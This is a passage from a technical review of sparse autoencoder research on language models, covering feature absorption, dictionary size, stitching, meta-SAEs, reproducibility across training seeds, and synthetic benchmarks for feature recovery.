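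Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active on average, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones and slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that their nested loss doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

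The matching-pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues instead changes the encoder, which chooses atoms one at a time:

1. It starts with a residual equal to the whole activation.
2. It selects the atom with the largest inner product with the residual.
3. It subtracts the residual's projection onto that atom, and repeats from step 2.

After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just selected, so the next atom captures something that the previous one did not. If an activation contains a parent at strength 2 and a perpendicular child at strength 1, the encoder selects the parent first and then the child. Composition can still occur, however. If both strengths are 1 and the dictionary also contains their normalised sum, that atom has an inner product of 1.41 with the activation, compared with 1 for the parent or child, so the encoder selects it and leaves no residual. Whether the hierarchy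 appears therefore depends on training, though on synthetic trees the matching-pursuit SAE preserved it better than the other designs, including Matryoshka.

### Stitching dictionaries together

To measure what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They compare each atom in the larger SAE with its closest counterpart in the smaller one:

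- If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, the latent is novel, and they add it to the smaller SAE.
- Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent, and they swap it for the latents it resembles. Where several latents on either side resemble one another, they swap the whole group.

The similarity threshold of 0.7 was chosen by adding latents one at a time. For SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, latents below the threshold usually reduced the reconstruction error. Latents above it usually increased the error, because the stitched SAE then represented the same information twice.

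Compared with an SAE with 768 latents, one with 1,536 had 657 novel latents (43% of its total). Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One was a latent for the phrase "make sure", whose closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something, not just describing known concepts coarsely.

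The other 879 latents, called reconstruction latents, each resembled at least one of the smaller SAE's 768, so most of the larger SAE's extra capacity went to novel directions. Swapping these latents in for their counterparts in the smaller SAE usually reduced the number of active latents, so the larger SAE described much the same information more sparsely. Some reconstruction latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggests that they are compositions of them. By alternately adding and swapping latents, Leask's team moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

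Two SAEs of the same size agreed much more closely, with 94% of latents having a counterpart at a similarity above 0.7. Random differences between runs therefore can't explain most of the novel latents. Stitching also worked between Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the best threshold there was 0.4. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so the two models' proportions of novel latents aren't comparable.

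### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether latents in large SAEs can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the atoms of another SAE. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, applied to a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, represented each atom as a sum of about four meta-latents on average. The atom for Albert Einstein combined meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The atom for the Android operating system combined meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

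The team used GPT-4o-mini to describe the meta-latents and to test the descriptions. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with the most similar latents from the ordinary SAE, and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder, made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse. Latents in a large SAE therefore often look like combinations of latents from a small one.

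These experiments show that the smaller SAEs are incomplete and that many latents in the larger ones are not atomic. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and the rest could include a direction specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also decomposes atoms, not the network's activations. If texts about Einstein always activate the concept "scientist", absorption would add the direction for "scientist" to the Einstein atom even if the network had a separate atom for Einstein. The decomposition would look similar if the network represented Einstein only by combining more general concepts.

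Leask and colleagues remain uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They also kept sparsity roughly constant. The GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, but the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, so the results don't show what happens when that number also grows.

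### Persistence across sizes and data

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 produces vectors with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B produces vectors with 4,096. For each model they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings, with dictionary sizes doubling from 512 to 131,072 atoms. The number of active latents, k, rose from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

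They matched atoms one to one between each pair of SAEs, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. An atom is persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE. The table also shows how many atoms had a match when they retrained the Gemini SAE at the same size with a different random seed.

| Atoms | Matched in a second Gemini run | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
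| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At 4,096 atoms, about 70% persisted through five doublings. At 32,768 atoms, fewer persisted, but the Gemini figure was close to the agreement between two runs of the same size. Much of the instability at 32,768 atoms therefore seems to come from variation between training runs, which would affect a comparison between SAEs of any size. In the smallest dictionaries, almost all atoms recurred with a new seed, but many had no match in at least one larger SAE, as we would expect if small SAEs consistently learn mixtures that larger ones separate.

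Common features persisted more often, as the recovery principle predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. This doesn't strongly favour the atomic theory, because common features have more training examples, which should make them more stable under many other theories.

The principle also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share features that are common in both datasets. Peng's team trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on different subsets, such as Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia data. Across pairs of training sets, 26–59% of the atoms had matches, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%). A stricter rule, which discarded any match with a competing partner above 0.7, lowered the SAE range only slightly, to 25–57%.

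Principal components are a weak baseline, though. Each must be perpendicular to all the others, so a change in one constrains the rest. There are also only a few thousand of them, so each has fewer possible matches than an SAE atom. The comparison shows that SAEs recover more shared directions than PCA, but not that those directions are atomic.

### Parents and children in large dictionaries

The recovery principle does not cover hierarchies, so Peng and colleagues prove Theorem 3 separately for families of one parent and two children. Each input activates a fixed number of families, with the parent and exactly one child active in each. A dictionary with m atoms has room for m/3 complete families. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers all three members of a family if that family is common enough compared with the total frequency of the families that do not fit.

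The theorem guarantees only that three latents are active on the right inputs. It can't guarantee the directions of their atoms, because the identity above allows different values of λ. It assumes that the SAE has the correct sparsity and that the strengths of all active features vary over the full range. The toy model of Chanin and colleagues gives every feature strength 1, which violates the second assumption, so the absorption in that model does not contradict the theorem.

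To test the prediction, Peng's team labelled three real hierarchies: the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words, the continents and countries of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold with the best F1 on half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms, so larger SAEs were better at detecting broad categories as well as narrow ones.

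Some parent latents disappeared at middle dictionary sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows the share of words with each prefix that activated the best Gemini latent for the letter "a".

| Atoms | Active latents | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

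The SAE with 2,048 atoms had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which covered most of the words that the general latent missed. But these SAEs also differed in how many latents could be active at once. When Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller ones with 128 active latents, the dip at middle sizes disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The general latent's return in larger dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that size alone restores lost features.

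The team also looked for hierarchies without using labels, by finding pairs of latents where one is usually active when the other is. The largest Gemini SAE contained 114,762 such parent–child pairs, forming chains such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". These pairs show that broad and narrow latents coexist in one dictionary, but they don't rule out absorption, because the parent could be inactive on up to about 30% of the child's inputs. Zhang and colleagues' false hierarchies also show that overlapping activity can reflect the encoder's geometry rather than related concepts.

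### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain these changes with a "molecular model", in which a learned atom may be a "molecule", a combination of the network's atomic features. Suppose texts about cats activate the features "pet" and "cat", texts about dogs activate "pet" and "dog", each activation has strength 1, and the three features' directions are perpendicular. The best dictionary then depends on how many atoms the SAE has for these three features.

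| Atoms available | Learned atoms, before rescaling | Active latents per text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

A dictionary with one or three atoms has a latent that is active on both cats and dogs, but a dictionary with two atoms does not, even though both of its atoms contain the direction for "pet".

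The table also shows that a bigger dictionary isn't enough to separate the molecules. Two atoms already reconstruct these texts perfectly with one active latent, so a third would improve reconstruction only if the features' strengths varied separately. For example, if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a single combined atom loses an eighth of the activations' average squared length. Separate atoms remove this error, but only if the SAE can have two latents active at once. Sparsity therefore affects atomicity, because when k is lower than the true number of active features, training can favor molecules however many atoms the SAE has.

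Peng's team looked for molecules in real SAEs by writing the atoms of smaller Gemini SAEs as combinations of the atoms in the largest one. In the 2,048-atom SAE, the atom for words starting with "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom. One atom in the 4,096-atom SAE mixed the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and the general idea of change. This method uses the largest SAE's atoms as its basic units, so it can't test whether those atoms would divide further.

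Comparing overlaps avoids this assumption. The median cosine similarity between atoms for different prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 atoms to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. This fits the idea that molecules share a parent component that atoms lack, though k also doubled, from 64 to 128. Peng and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge latent had neighbours for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks. These atoms may share a component for the city, which an SAE could separate if more latents were active.

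Simulations support the importance of sparsity. Peng's team generated activations from 4,096 known atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. When the SAE also used eight active latents, 94–96% of its latents persisted across larger dictionaries, where persistence meant an activity correlation of at least 0.8. Using far too few active latents sharply reduced this share. Persistence was lower in the real embedding models, even with a looser threshold of 0.7: 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted from 4,096 atoms upwards. The gap could be due to the wrong sparsity or to activations that are not exact sums of atoms.

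### How far the results conflict

The findings conflict little on completeness. Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries lack information that larger ones contain, as the recovery principle predicts. The two teams also measured different proportions. Leask's team measured how many latents in a larger SAE have a counterpart in a smaller one, while Peng's team measured how many atoms in a smaller SAE survive in every larger one. A larger dictionary could keep most of the smaller one's atoms even if nearly half of its own atoms were new.

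Researchers mainly disagree about whether larger dictionaries become more atomic. The "Einstein" result suggests that they learn more combinations, but Leask and colleagues obtained it from an SAE with about 42 of its 49,152 latents active at a time. According to the molecular model, that is too few for an SAE of that size. This explanation could become circular, because researchers could blame any failure to find atoms on the wrong sparsity. They need a way to choose k, the number of active latents, that doesn't depend on the result they hope to find. Peng and colleagues point to a proposal by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to choose the sparsity at which learned atoms overlap least. But that criterion could mislead if the network's own atoms overlap, as those for "Christmas" and "December" might.

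Matching atoms at a cosine similarity of 0.7 also can't reliably distinguish persistence from splitting. In the example above, the atom for "pet + cat" has a similarity of 0.71 with both "pet" and "cat", so it would match either. Absorption is even harder to detect this way, because the parent's atom can stay the same while its latent becomes inactive on many inputs. In the SAE with 2,048 atoms, for example, the "a" latent missed most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", although its atom was still close to the one in the largest SAE.

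Comparing activity is a better test, but a threshold of 0.7 is still lenient. If two latents detect the same rare concept with equal strength, but one is inactive on half of the inputs containing it, their correlation would still be about 0.71. The figures of 60% and 66% are therefore compatible with considerable absorption.

The evidence on first letters conflicts most directly. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, while Peng and colleagues, working with text embeddings, found the best letter latents in their largest SAEs. The number of active latents may explain part of the difference, but a Gemma activation also represents one token in context, whereas an embedding represents a whole text. In an early layer of Gemma, the strengths of "short" and "starts with S" may rise and fall together whenever the token "short" appears. Combining them in one atom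 would then add almost no reconstruction error, so neither a larger dictionary nor a higher k would strongly favor separating them. In embeddings, the strengths of parent and child features may vary more independently.

Neither team tested this explanation. Researchers could do so by training SAEs on one layer of a language model, varying the dictionary size and the number of active latents separately. They would then need to check whether the parent latents' atoms recur and whether those latents are active on all of their children's inputs.

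## Whether features recur across training runs and SAE designs

Training an SAE twice, changing only the seed, is a simpler test than changing its size. The seed is a number that determines the random weights from which training starts. If the network has one true list of atoms and training finds it, both runs should return the same list. In practice the two lists often overlap only partly, and the size of the overlap depends on how researchers match the atoms.

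### Matching two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two dictionaries first have to match their atoms, usually by cosine similarity. They can pair each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which allows several atoms to share a partner, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

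For example, suppose one SAE has atoms at 0 and 40 degrees in a plane, and another has atoms at 20 and 100 degrees. Both of the first SAE's atoms are closest to the one at 20 degrees, but the best one-to-one matching pairs the atom at 40 degrees with the one at 100.

| Pairing | Average similarity | Share of atoms above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 100% |
| One-to-one | 0.72 | 50% |

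With large SAEs, the pairing rule has mattered much less than this, because most atoms have different nearest neighbours. The similarity threshold for a match matters more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two BatchTopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, one trained on a tenth as much data as the other. The share of matching latents was 62% at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7. Even 0.3 is well above chance, since a random direction's nearest neighbour among 16,384 others in Pythia's 768 dimensions has a similarity of only about 0.14. But 0.7 is not a strict standard, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees.

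Some researchers report an average similarity instead of the share above a threshold, but an average can hide large differences between atoms. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8, or that three-quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.2. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports an average, a share above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder rows to match.

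Researchers can also test a match by its effects. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) replaces a latent with its supposed match and measures how much the reconstruction and the model's predictions change. It does this for SAEs on different layers, but the same test would work for SAEs trained with different seeds.

### SAEs that differ only in their seed

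Early results suggested that the random seed made little difference. Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between two SAEs of the same size, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its atom were both matched to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were shared between SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

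Seven more SAEs were then trained on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched. So some latents recur often and many rarely recur, and training a few more seeds would not reveal a complete list.

Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents. It was higher for ReLU SAEs, which may explain the earlier results, which came from smaller ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition of activation space rather than a universal list of the model's features. They attribute the differences to the many local minima in the SAE's loss.

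### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic. They want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs, because otherwise each new SAE needs new labels, and nobody can reliably replicate an explanation built from its latents. They answer the objection that this could discourage exploratory work by saying that a single run is enough for exploration but not for claims about causes or safety.

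Song's team measured agreement as the average absolute cosine similarity under one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, scored 0.80. About 83% of the paired atoms had a similarity above 0.58, so the high average does not come from a small group of near-identical pairs. However, the team tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is an attainable score but not a typical one. Their SAEs also had half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose's, were trained on a different part of the network, and could score well without matching encoder rows.

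In synthetic data, where the true atoms are known, Song and colleagues found that low agreement between runs can have different causes.

| Latents | True atoms | Similarity to true atoms | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents for 80 atoms, the SAE recovers nearly all the true atoms, but its 80 spare latents differ between runs. With 80 latents for 800 atoms, the SAE has to omit or merge most atoms, and runs differ in how they do this. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't by itself show that an SAE has missed the true atoms.

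Both situations can occur in one SAE, because it assigns more latents to common concepts than to rare ones. On Pythia, the average similarity between runs was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest. The low similarity for rare latents is a problem if SAEs are meant to find rare but important concepts.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Comparing two runs shows how many latents match, but finding out whether a given latent usually recurs takes more runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own atom.

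The average rate was about 75%, but most latents had rates near 0% or 100%. The team called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. In different tallies, 45–52% of latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable. Agreement was much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because this test ignores the encoder.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer" or to grammatical roles.

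Gerasimov's team compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by switching off a random group of stable ones and, separately, a group of unstable ones four times as large. Based on average frequencies, the unstable group had about 1.6 times as many activations in total. But removing it barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable group did much more damage. Stable latents also tend to reach higher activation values, which may explain part of the difference.

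Even so, unstable latents are not just noise. The team pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. But some of its atoms became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that directions specific to one run can help with reconstruction.

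### Different atoms in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents may divide up the same subspace in different ways. The effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a group of atoms uses, was 450 to 500 out of 768 for unstable atoms and about 620 for stable ones. They also found that the main directions of the unstable atoms in one run accounted for nearly as much of the unstable atoms in other runs as they did in their own run.

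This shows that the unstable atoms occupy similar parts of activation space in every run. But the subspace is so large that a random subspace of the same size would contain about 60% of a random direction's squared length. The runs also all use the same activations, so their atoms could share main directions just because the activations vary most along them. The result therefore doesn't show that particular groups of unstable latents represent particular concepts.

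A synthetic experiment tested the mechanism more directly, using 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight atoms, all with strength 1. The 80 atoms outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. The uniqueness theorems do not cover so many atoms in one plane.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low rate. With four evenly spaced atoms, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them, so every atom in the plane would have a match. The SAEs must therefore have learned very few atoms in the plane, or atoms that point partly out of it.

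The data also contain more information about the 20 atoms than the SAEs recovered. If the eight atoms are a random draw without repeats, about a third of activations contain exactly one atom from the plane, and subtracting the other seven leaves that atom. Gerasimov's team used a version of this idea. They selected activations with one active unstable latent, subtracted the stable latents' contributions and clustered what remained. The clusters partly recovered the true atoms, so the instability is at least partly a failure of SAE training and doesn't prove that the atoms are unidentifiable. The method requires knowing the number of atoms in advance, so it would not transfer directly to a language model. The team also doesn't claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

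Crowding can also make atoms look more stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) use six statistics from a single run to predict which TopK latents will recur in other runs. The best predictor is how crowded an atom's surroundings are, and atoms in dense regions are more likely to recur. Predicting recurrence this way could save researchers from training many SAEs. But an atom in a crowded region has more potential matches in another run, so part of the effect may come from how researchers define a match.

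### SAE designs, longer training and a random network

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with other SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
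| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. Like the ReLU SAE, it was more stable than TopK with 64 active latents but reconstructed less accurately. Greater stability doesn't always mean lower accuracy, though. The JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as TopK with 80 active latents and had a third as many unstable latents, although it used slightly more latents per token.

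Song and colleagues instead found the highest agreement with TopK and BatchTopK. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which agreed poorly and lowered the average. The studies also used different models, settings and measures, so they don't establish which design is generally the most reproducible.

As Gerasimov's team increased the training data for TopK from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. The unstable share also depends on the model and layer. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B.

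As a control, the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. The text and the SAE's design alone therefore can't explain the stability found in the trained model. That stability depends on something GPT-2 acquired in training, but the control does not show whether it acquired a list of separate features.

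### Similar performance with different features

An SAE can perform well long before its latents stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs for three language models on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction after 25 million tokens was often nearly as good as after 500 million. Other measures, such as how well a single latent detects a given concept, did not improve consistently with more data.

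Agreement between individual latents kept growing. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. A latent has a consistent partner if its encoder row and its atom select the same latent in the 500-million-token SAE. It has a close match if both similarities are also at least 0.7.

| Tokens | Consistent partner, BatchTopK | Close match, BatchTopK | Close match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
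| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Latents that are consistently matched can still have different meanings. In one moderately similar pair, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Even these figures may overstate how well independent runs agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh's team describe, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a starting point. A shared starting point also accounts for much of the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report a similar problem with Gemma Scope, whose developers used one seed for the whole collection.

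Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that both SAEs have the same objective, that their average losses approach the same limit, that training finds the best solution, and that this solution is unique. More data improves the estimate of the loss but can't make the best solution unique.

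### Different designs, same shape

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that their atoms aligned only weakly. SpaDE's atoms differed most from the others, as expected, because they are points rather than directions. The codes for random inputs aligned slightly better but still showed no clear correspondence. For inputs from a single manifold, such as colours, the codes aligned strongly. They conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry of a concept even when they represent it with different latents.

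Much of this agreement may follow from accurate reconstruction. For example, two dictionaries might each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced atoms, one set rotated by 20 degrees from the other. Their latents would respond to different arcs, but both codes would trace a closed loop, because the decoder can't reconstruct different points from the same code. The agreement would then show that both SAEs kept a shape already in the activations. It also depends on researchers choosing the manifold in advance, so it doesn't show that an SAE can find the concept unaided.

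### Comparing different language models

Atoms from different language models have no common coordinates, and often not even the same number of dimensions, so cosine similarity can't match them. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead pair latents that are active on the same tokens. They then test whether the paired atoms are arranged similarly in the two models, using two scores:

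- SVCCA keeps the main directions of each set of atoms and finds the linear combinations of them that correlate most strongly between the models.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether atoms that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. The models therefore share some large-scale structure, but the distances between individual atoms agree much less.

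Lan's team also compared groups of latents for particular subjects. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. Latents for countries scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but only 0.39 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs. When the team compared SAEs from a trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a randomised copy, both measures gave very low scores.

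These scores usually cover only about 20% of the latent pairs. The team removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose members shared none of their five most activating tokens, and duplicates. The models in each comparison also used the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The results are good evidence that related models arrange some common concepts similarly, but they do not show which features all language models share.

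### What repetition can show

The recurrence of an atom, a subspace or a shape gives different amounts of evidence for a true feature basis. If an atom recurs, it keeps its direction and only its position in the dictionary and its length may change, so it could be an entry in a fixed list. If only a subspace recurs, as may be the case for GPT-2's unstable latents, the atoms within it can change, and the data have not determined a single set. If only a shape recurs, as on Bhalla's manifolds or between language models, even the directions it occupies may differ.

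The usual similarity threshold can also make a recurring subspace look like recurring atoms. If two dictionaries each cover the same circle with eight evenly spaced atoms, every atom in one matches an atom in the other with a similarity of at least 0.92, whatever the rotation between them. Researchers comparing seeds would class all eight atoms as stable, even though their positions on the circle are arbitrary. Comparing which inputs activate each latent would reveal more of the difference.

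Even an atom that recurs exactly may not be a unit the network uses. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, as long as no two components have equal variance, but few researchers would call those directions the network's features. Different runs of an SAE share a loss function and its biases, so if sparsity favours combined atoms such as "blue square", every run can learn the same ones. The smallest Gemini SAE may be an example, since most of its atoms recurred with a new seed but many had no match in at least one larger SAE.

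Random-network controls rule out explanations for recurring features that depend only on the text or the SAE, but a trained network can contain reproducible information that its later layers don't use. For example, an atom for "square" could recur in every run even if those layers never use an object's shape.

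## What good reconstruction and readable labels show

Researchers usually support the claim that an SAE has found real features by showing that it reconstructs activations accurately and that people or language models can describe what its latents respond to. But an SAE can meet both criteria even when its features are wrong, some of its parts are random, or the network it was trained on has learned nothing.

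### Accurate reconstruction with the wrong atoms

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data.

In a version of the data where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a BatchTopK atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to identify the features that the other three designs missed. The team attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active atoms for each input, which leaves less room for alternative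 ways to encode that input.

In the other version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Much of this gap between reconstruction and recovery arises because some features occur far more often than others. The most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all activity, while the less common half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss that half and lose almost no explained variance.

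Frequency can't explain the failures when all features are equally common, but the size of the dictionary can. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, so subtracting its contribution removes about 11% of the vector's squared length. Doing this 20 times removes more than 80%, even if the directions are unrelated to how the data was generated. Explaining two-thirds of the variance with 20 atoms is therefore weak evidence that they are the right ones.

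### A benchmark with hierarchies

Korznikov's synthetic features are independent of one another, unlike most real concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates more realistic data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two-thirds of the features belong to parent–child hierarchies in which siblings exclude one another. The data also include weaker correlations between features. Every activation is still a sum of fixed directions plus a constant, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction.

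The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that language models have more features than any SAE has latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 15 to 45 latents active and compared each latent with its closest true feature. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best, although they reconstructed poorly. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised linear probes on the 4,096 most common features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored similarly, in the middle on both counts. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but matched the features poorly.

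A further experiment on the matching-pursuit result varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more, and the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, even though the features it learned matched the true features less well.

Matching pursuit selects atoms one at a time, and irrelevant atoms are more useful to it when directions are crowded into fewer dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions, the best-fitting one removes about 5% of the remaining activation in 256 dimensions but less than 1% in 1,536. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this use of irrelevant atoms as exploiting superposition noise. It complicates the case for the more expressive encoders that O'Neill and colleagues favoured, because an encoder that is better at finding sparse codes can also be better at finding atoms that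 fit by chance.

### What a synthetic dictionary can test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs can fail even when a true dictionary exists, so a similar failure on a language model is weak evidence that the model has no true dictionary. But the results can't show that the hypothesis is true of language models, because the benchmark is built on that assumption.

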